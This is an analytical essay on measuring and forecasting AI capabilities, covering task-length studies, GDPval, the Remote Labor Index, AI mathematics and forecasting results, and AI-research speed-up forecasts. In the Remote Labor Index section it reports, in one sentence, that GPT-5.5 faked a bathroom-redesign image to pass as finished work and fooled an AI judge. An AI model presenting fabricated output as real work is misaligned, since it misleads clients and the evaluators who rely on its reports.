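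MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the first results in April, contrasted them with METR's evidence of rapid surges. But the two groups tested different kinds of work in different ways, so each could be right about the tasks it tested.

When Mertens and colleagues removed METR's shortest tasks from the data, the slope of METR's curve fell only slightly, from 1.08 to 0.99. AI almost always completes those tasks, so including them could make the curve steeper.

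Errors in the durations are a more serious possibility. METR timed people doing many of its tasks, while MIT's raters estimated how long each assignment would take, usually after reading the AI responses. If many of the estimates were wrong, the study would have mixed up short and long tasks, making length seem less important than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. An error that large seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since two people's times on one of METR's tasks typically differ by a factor of about 2.3.

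Errors in human grading could also flatten the curve. Suppose the true success rates on two kinds of task are 50% and 12%, and raters get one verdict in five wrong at random. The measured rates would be 50% and 27%. To produce a slope as flat as MIT's, raters would have to get about four verdicts in ten wrong, which is little better than tossing a coin. Random mistakes alone are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although they could add to the effect of poor time estimates.

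It is harder to rule out a systematic error in which raters miss more mistakes in longer tasks, making AI seem better at those tasks than it is. One response to the restaurant assignment charged too much for the shared starter, a mistake that a careful waiter could spot. But the flaws in a nine-month leadership programme may become visible only when a company tries to run it. METR's automatic scoring avoids this problem, but it only covers work that a program can check.

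How the researchers chose and wrote the assignments probably matters too. They kept only tasks on which a language model could help and rejected assignments that depended on missing information or required anything other than text. Fitting a whole job into 150 words removes much of what makes a long job difficult, such as finding the right files, getting answers from colleagues and recovering from an early mistake. A person might spend a week designing the leadership programme, but the model only had to describe a design in 700 words. In METR's longer tasks, an agent must carry out many steps that depend on one another, and one uncorrected error can ruin the result.

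The subject of the work seems to matter less. For computer and mathematical occupations in the MIT study, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds by 0.29, almost the same as in the whole study. That figure should have been much closer to METR's if long tasks were especially hard for AI in software.

### The projection to 2030

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect that by 2030 AI will complete most of the tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time, and produce work better than an average worker's 78% to 91% of the time. Near-perfect success at an average worker's standard could take until about 2035.

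The forecast changed little as the study grew. The April version, which had only about 17,000 ratings (Axios, *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, 2026), projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029 (ZDNET, *New MIT jobs report*, 2026). One more year at the pace in the July version would raise those figures to about 86% and 97%.

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and an unnamed technology company paid for the research. Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep expanding so quickly and progress in algorithms and hardware may slow. But the newest model in their data was GPT-5, released in August 2025. If progress has sped up since then, as the latest measurements from Epoch AI and METR may indicate, the projection could be too low.

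### Finished products and whole projects

Two other tests require more than a written response. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. In one task, the AI has to produce a one-page PDF stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor and listing the inputs and outputs. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had a 70.9% win rate, counting ties, against industry professionals on these tasks. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines what that figure means.

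In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 1,866, on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a separate ranking that uses the same tasks. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within ten points of it, too close to tell the three apart. The scores are Elo ratings calculated from comparisons between AI systems, so they don't measure how often judges would prefer a model's work to a professional's. Artificial Analysis fixed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1,600, so Opus 5.5's score implies that judges would prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time.

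The other test, the Remote Labor Index, uses 240 freelance projects from Upwork that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. None requires talking to the client. Trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

| Test | What the AI produces | Success at the end of 2025 or earlier |
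|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | One written response | Just over 70% for leading models, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| GDPval | A finished document or other file | 70.9% for GPT-5.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | All the files for a freelance project | 2.5% for GPT-5.2 |

The ability to work in many steps doesn't explain the gap between the last two rows, because GDPval tasks also involve extended work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that recent models took between 24 and 60 turns on a typical GDPval task. Freelance projects often require specialised software, and the evaluators judge everything the AI delivers. When the index was new, they judged the quality too poor in 45.6% of the failed projects and found missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Other failures included corrupt files and a house whose shape changed from one view to the next.

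By autumn 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%. The top two scores differ by one project out of 240. Fable 5's score, first published as 16.1%, is now 15.8%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls interrupted the original test after 218 projects.

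Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, tried to replace them with an AI judge. The center's paper, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports that the judge matched the human success rate of about 3% on the older models used to calibrate it, but gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.25% that people gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model in the right program.

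Even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but noted that the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

The Remote Labor Index also helps with the disagreement between MIT and METR. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Some music that a professional can transcribe quickly is still beyond AI, while AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The agents had up to 24 hours per project, so MIT's use of single responses can't be the only reason success stays flat as tasks get longer. Human grading and the variety of the work remain plausible reasons, but the index recorded so few successes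 that the shape of its curve is uncertain.

But progress on these projects was fast. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 21.25% about a year later, a gain of 2.35 in log-odds, compared with 0.41 a year in the MIT study. Some of the gain came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, and raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The starting score also represented only six successful projects. Even so, Mertens and colleagues' conclusion that a rising tide gives workers and governments several years to adapt depends on the pace they measured up to August 2025. A flat curve means that AI improves at short and long tasks together, but it can still go from rarely to frequently succeeding at them within a couple of years.

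## Case records: mathematics and forecasting

In July 2025, AI models did well in a mathematics contest for secondary-school students. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Researchers tested AI on mathematics often between those dates, so most of the intermediate steps have a date and some have a success rate. A similar record exists for forecasting, which means estimating the probability of future events. By the spring of 2026, AI could forecast roughly as well as professionals, although forecasting differs from mathematics in ways that should have made it harder to learn.

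### Mathematics, step by step

In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter reports that two models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, like almost every student, failed on the hardest. Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who that month listed likely obstacles to AI doing good research on its own, including long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

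The best repeated measurement since then comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems that they have solved but not published. Anyone could enter the first round in February 2026. AI models solved over half of the ten problems, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The organisers ran the second round themselves, and the AI systems got no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

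| Date | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mathematical Olympiad | 5 of 6 |
| February 2026 | First Proof, first round | Over half of 10, some with human help |
| May 2026 | Open problems posed by Paul Erdős | 9 of 353 |
| June 2026 | First Proof, second round | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best system |
| August 2026 | Major open problems, announced by OpenAI | 10, out of an unknown number |
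| October 2026 | Open problems, announced by OpenAI | 372 of about 4,000, fully or partly |
| October 2026 | First Proof, third round | 9 of 10 for the best system |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Proved, with some human guidance |

Someone who followed only First Proof would probably call the change gradual. The best system in June was ProofCouncil, a harness (a program that calls AI models, checks their work and makes them try again) that uses models from several companies. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five problems without a harness. In October, First Proof (2026) found that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had solved seven, in each case two more than in June. The cost had fallen from $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's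 models.

Ten problems are too few to measure the pace precisely. A system that can solve 70% of such problems would get nine or more of the ten right about 15% of the time. The rounds also differed in difficulty. The organisers accepted problems with proofs of up to five pages in the first round, eight in the second and twelve in the third. Before the second round, contributors tested their candidate problems on several strong models for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any of the ten problems that the organisers eventually used. If each round excludes problems that recent models can already solve, the scores will understate how much AI has improved between rounds.

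### Ten results in August, 372 in October

The announcements about famous open problems look much more abrupt. In May, OpenAI's AI disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra. OpenAI announced its ten results on August 1. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that one of them, a result in Ramsey theory, was something he hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. Two months later, OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once.

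But the number of results depends on how many problems a company tries as well as on how good its AI is. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results, a rate of about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which would be about 6% of the problems it tried. At 9%, a company that tried 100 problems would announce about nine results, so the rise from ten results to 372 could come entirely from trying more problems. The paper also cites a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the earlier problems were probably easier.

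In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to remove such effects. They drew on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that companies announce successes without failures and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. They gave every AI system the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and four other systems solved none.

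GPT-6 Astra's results on the two tests differ widely, although both contain research mathematics. Every problem in First Proof's third round had a solution of at most 12 pages, while nobody knew how long a solution to any of the 68 problems would be, or whether existing methods could produce one. Bloom had also picked the 68 for their difficulty and interest. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) had reported an agent that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars a problem. The later 3% was on a harder selection from the problems that remained, so the similar percentages don't show that AI hardly improved over the summer.

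### The Riemann hypothesis

A single problem is either open or solved, so any solution looks abrupt unless people can measure partial progress. They can for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function whose zeros (the inputs at which its value is 0) determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2.

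Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zeros lie to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released the full proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, reports that the checks took less than 48 hours.

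On this measure, mathematicians excluded no strip of fixed width for over a century. Then a quarter of the area was excluded in October and the rest about six weeks later. The mathematical advance was abrupt, but AI's ability may have risen steadily until it was sufficient for the problem. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had already published an attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis. Extra compute may also have helped. OpenAI stated that its October result didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean that it needed far more compute than the others. Alpöge described guiding Claude's approach until the model pulled ahead near the end, so the proof doesn't show what the AI could have done alone.

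### Peaks and valleys inside one field

In nearly all of the most famous problems AI had solved by August 2026, it found an example or a counterexample rather than proving that something is always true. Gowers doubted that AI has a special talent for examples, since almost all mathematical research involves looking for something, such as a useful intermediate step. He suggested instead that AI benefits from knowing a great deal of mathematics and from being fast enough to try many unpromising ideas. If so, AI would do best on problems that can be solved through many fairly ordinary attempts, and worse on problems where a mathematician needs what he called "nose", the ability to judge early which approaches to drop.

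A mathematician's sense of which steps are promising matters more in longer proofs. Suppose a proof takes 12 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step. That makes 10¹² possible routes, too many to explore in detail. A mathematician who can rule out seven of the ten choices at every step has only 3¹², or about 530,000, routes left. For a proof of four steps, the same pruning cuts 10,000 routes to 81, but a fast computer can explore all 10,000 without it.

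Gowers expected AI to keep improving quickly, and his description of its successes soon went out of date. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples, and the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about every zero in the strip. It is less clear whether AI has acquired a "nose" for promising approaches or has become better at searching without one. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all the October results came from one agent and one prompt. The results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failed attempts took equally long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per result, which is still far too little for a search by thousands of agents. This is some evidence that the model was choosing its approaches fairly well.

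An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Curves of high rank are extremely rare. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and that the record rose by only one in the next 18 years. Then Alpöge and Ava Howell, working with Claude, found a curve of rank at least 30. The public Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard dates *curve #273* August 20, 2026, and *curve #302*, of rank at least 31, three days later.

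Progress then slowed. By mid-November, people using AI had searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32. All the new records relied on the technique Elkies introduced in 2006, though one amateur found new surfaces to use it on. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks settling this would take a "genuine new idea", and Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes saw no sign that any person or computer had one. Quanta Magazine published this on November 19, under a headline about AI's current limits. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day. Evidently, a problem's fame is a poor guide to whether AI will solve it before another in the same field.

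First Proof found unevenness on a smaller scale. In June, one system solved a problem about randomly changing systems with a new method that impressed the referees, but no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The AI proofs often covered routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra got seven problems right, but the reviewers thought only four of its ten answers gave adequate credit to earlier work.

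### Forecasting

Metaculus, a website where people predict world events, has compared AI with professional forecasters since 2024. A typical question asks how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Programmers enter bots that look up the news, put the question to one or more language models and submit a forecast. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, combines their forecasts and compares the result with the combined forecast of ten professionals. If an event happens, the bots' score is:

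score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it, for example 49% instead of 60%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given it 59.3% instead of 60%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
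| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

The first five rows come from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* and the last from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The final range is estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, which means that chance alone could easily produce a gap of the size observed. Given that range, the bots might have been several points better or worse than the professionals in the summer.

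The bots made no visible progress relative to the professionals over the first four seasons, and then the gap almost disappeared. The improvement is real, since the ranges for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap. But Metaculus didn't compare the teams between those two seasons, so the bots could have improved steadily for half a year without anyone seeing it. The earlier decline may also be due to chance, since Metaculus points out that the true score could have been about −15 in all four seasons.

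Better language models alone may not explain the improvement. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots the same simple prompt. The bot using OpenAI's o3, the best model in the same kind of test a year earlier, finished less than 3 points behind the best of the 65, which used GPT-5.1. By then, the gap between bots and professionals had shrunk by almost 19 points. Metaculus' best simple bot fell from second place among 96 bots to 18th among 173, as other programmers built better harnesses. Those programmers' bots also used newer models, mostly GPT-5.4, so the effect of the harnesses is hard to separate from that of the models.

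Nine of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But on some ForecastBench questions, AI systems receive the current prediction market price, which is already a good forecast, so they can do well without much judgment of their own. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 entrants clearly beat that price. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, adds that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. AI may be much further behind on questions about the next decade, but testing that will take a decade.

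### Possible causes of the order

One explanation for why AI learns some things first is that people or computers can easily check the answers. In August 2025, *LLMs in math* (Pixton, 2025), a mathematician's notes on using these models, gave this as a general principle but counted mathematics as hard to check, because telling whether a mathematical statement is true is harder than running code to see whether it works. Lean automates the mathematical check. Chaudhuri reports that even a basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it, solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

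Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation even in mathematics. First Proof's systems wrote ordinary proofs for human referees, and only 42% of OpenAI's 372 October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had to withdraw three of the results and repair 14 others. AI systems can also check their own work or one another's, as ProofCouncil does, but less reliably than Lean.

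Being able to check answers helps in two ways. During training, developers can reward right answers. Afterwards, an AI system can discard its wrong answers and try again. Forecasting has only the first advantage, because nobody can check a forecast before the event. Even the outcome is weak evidence of any one forecast's quality. Suppose the true probability of each event is 60%, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 49%. The better forecaster would gain only about 2.4 points per question on average, with swings of more than 20 points from one question to the next. It would take roughly 300 independent questions to distinguish this difference clearly from chance.

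Forecasting also has slow feedback, because many questions take months to resolve. If AI needed quick feedback on new questions, it should still have been far behind in 2026. Developers can avoid the wait by testing a system on past events, as some of the bot makers surveyed by Metaculus recommended. They also warned against doing this naively, and one danger is that the model has already read about the outcome. AI forecasting may therefore still depend on quick feedback from old questions.

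Plentiful training data explains some of the record in mathematics. In First Proof's second round, three systems solved a problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar one. But Gowers notes that published proofs mostly leave out failed attempts, so they teach little about how to choose an approach. Litt had also named a lack of data as an obstacle, yet AI began solving research problems within about seven months. In forecasting, news and history are plentiful, but there are far fewer records of how a good forecaster turned such information into a probability. In both fields, AI had plenty of facts but few examples of expert judgment. If those examples were essential, developers must have found a substitute, perhaps by letting models practise.

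Commercial effort is easier to test, because companies put much more of it into mathematics than into forecasting. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes for the whole spring tournament, and hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots. A field can therefore advance quickly with little investment of its own if it benefits from investment in general models. Mathematics provides some evidence for this too. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that many of the advances up to May came from general-purpose models with no special mathematical training.

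But research mathematics also seems to depend on something that general benchmarks measure poorly and that the leading companies have worked on more. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. In May, Epoch AI found that such models were only about four months behind the best on general benchmarks. In October, First Proof tested a harness built on Kimi K3. Every answer contained major errors, and the reviewers thought the system generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025, ten months earlier. This was only one system with one harness.

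Better reasoning, with more computing for each answer, could explain progress in both fields. Metaculus compared eight models at ordinary and high reasoning settings, and all eight did better at the high setting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) also connects progress in forecasting to the reasoning that lets AI solve open mathematical problems. A shared cause would make the two capabilities partly a bundle, but harnesses, training methods and spending also changed over the same period, and two cases are too few to separate so many causes.

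Mathematics and forecasting are also both successes. To test whether a cause is enough to produce rapid progress, researchers need fields where the cause is present but AI has improved slowly. Driving may be one. Companies have spent heavily on it, cars record enormous amounts of data, and a driver's mistakes often show within seconds. Yet in METR's comparison of fields, AI's time horizon grew much more slowly in driving than in software or contest mathematics. Physical work may have obstacles that don't show up in mathematics or forecasting.

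AI progress in mathematics and forecasting is also well documented because both eventually produce answers that people can score. Research judgment, on which METR found AI much weaker, is harder to score, as are negotiation and political strategy. If AI had become as good at negotiating between 2025 and 2026 as it did at forecasting, we would have no comparable series of scores to show when the change happened.

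## Forecasts of the order of arrival

In 2016, AI Impacts and several academic partners asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Ten years later, we can compare some of their median answers with what happened.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | About 2022 | Not reached |
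| Write a secondary-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Reached a few years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | Reached |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, including choosing the theorems | About 2060 | Partly reached |

The surveyed researchers expected robots to fold laundry nearly three decades before AI could match the best mathematics students, but AI matched the students first. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November podcast discussion, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind was still predicting that robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Moravec's old observation that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning would have given a more accurate order than the survey did.

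AI has only partly reached the last milestone because the milestone includes deciding what to prove. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics.

The 2016 survey also covered four occupations: truck driver, shop assistant, surgeon and AI researcher. The AI researchers surveyed expected their own job to be automated last, but some of the most influential forecasts of 2026 put it among the first.

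### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023. Half the broad questions were about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. The other half were about every occupation instead of every task, and the median answer was 2116.

Those answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods by the research organisation RAND, describes the later milestone as one that also requires economic deployment. But the survey's instructions were to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone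 would adopt it. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway. It's also easier to imagine obstacles to automating a whole job, such as a nurse's or a judge's, than to automating "tasks". Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile their own answers.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. The survey asked some people for the chance of a milestone by a given year and others for the year when the chance would reach a given level. According to RAND's review, such framing effects can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Both medians had also moved since 2022, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. A difference of a few years between two milestones in such a survey is therefore very weak evidence of their order.

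Newer forecasts mostly give earlier dates. RAND's review found central estimates in the 2030s among prediction markets and models based on computing power. But these forecasts usually give a date for AGI as a whole, so they provide little information about which capabilities come before it.

### The AI Futures Model

One research organisation, the AI Futures Project, does forecast a sequence. It is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) turned this sequence into equations with the following milestones.

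| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all the researchers too, with judgment as good as the best of them |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds its median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task |
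| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task |

The model starts with coding. Its original version extended METR's trend in time horizons and used a guess of the horizon an automated coder would need. As AI gets better at coding, researchers can set up experiments faster. But they still have to run them on a limited number of chips, so each further improvement in coding helps less.

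The second stage depends on what the project calls research taste, which is the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. Better taste produces more progress from each experiment, so it helps even when the supply of chips is fixed. An AI system with better taste can then help build a successor with even better taste.

Better taste can keep speeding up progress by itself only if it improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, and the project's model allows for either outcome. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three.

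The model's weakest step in ordering other capabilities is its conversion from AI research ability to general ability, which the project acknowledges is "very rough". The model gives a detailed order for the skills of an AI company's staff, then more or less assumes that the remaining cognitive skills arrive together. It doesn't calculate separately when AI will master biology, persuasion or hacking.

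### Why the dates moved

The project's forecasts moved later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The model's median for a milestone similar to the automated coder is 2027 or 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar shift for Lifland |
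| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasts from August onwards assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

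Time horizons turned out to be an unreliable basis for the model's forecasts. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon about a thousand times as long as today's, which is ten doublings, and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, AI reaches that horizon in 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it takes 64. Early data can't easily distinguish these cases. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing only this assumption could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model, which has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33, predicted almost complete automation of AI research around 2032.

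*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecasting method based on uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would arrive in November 2027.

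A third method used the growth of AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems because he chose the uncertain numbers for all three. He hadn't calculated the results beforehand, but someone who already expects automation in about 2028 may well choose numbers that produce that date.

The two largest revisions had much the same cause. In December 2025 the project lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before fully automating it, which made its forecast dates three to five years later. In November 2026 a study at Anthropic suggested that this speed-up was already large, and the dates moved earlier.

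### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly its models had improved before and after October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.

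METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration in research. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

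Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

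The estimate also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR said the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's main estimate of 1.9 is a big surprise compared with earlier forecasts, but its lower estimate of 1.4 is hardly one, so the choice between them matters a great deal for forecasting. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times the old level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. With an overall figure of 1.4, the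 same calculation gives about 1.3, which is at the top of the range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

### From faster models to faster researchers

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026) worked this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence.

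Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve by more than twice their old rate to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimated two to three times. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

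rate of improvement in algorithms = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments is unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Cotra therefore put today's effect at about ten times, as though each researcher had ten working days in every actual day. Anthropic staff, asked informally, put it at about twelve times.

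Other measurements of AI's effect on workers are lower, but they are older and cover different people. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of past studies where people overestimated the benefit. A controlled experiment would be better evidence than people's impressions, but when METR (2026) tried to run one, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably underestimated the effect.

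The Anthropic study supports the first part of the AI Futures Model's feedback loop, that AI can speed up AI research well before it replaces the researchers. It is much weaker evidence that the speed-up will keep growing, because a company could double its pace once and then continue at the new pace. Forecasters need several measurements over time to distinguish a one-time increase from continuing growth. When Lifland and colleagues restricted their model to runs in which AI had made research 1.7 times as fast by November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required research to be 1.2 times as fast in May, the median moved later, because growth between the two points was slower than in most of the earlier runs.

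The group's simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out, and another extrapolated AI users' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Several of these methods rely on data from the same company, so if that data is misleading, many of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

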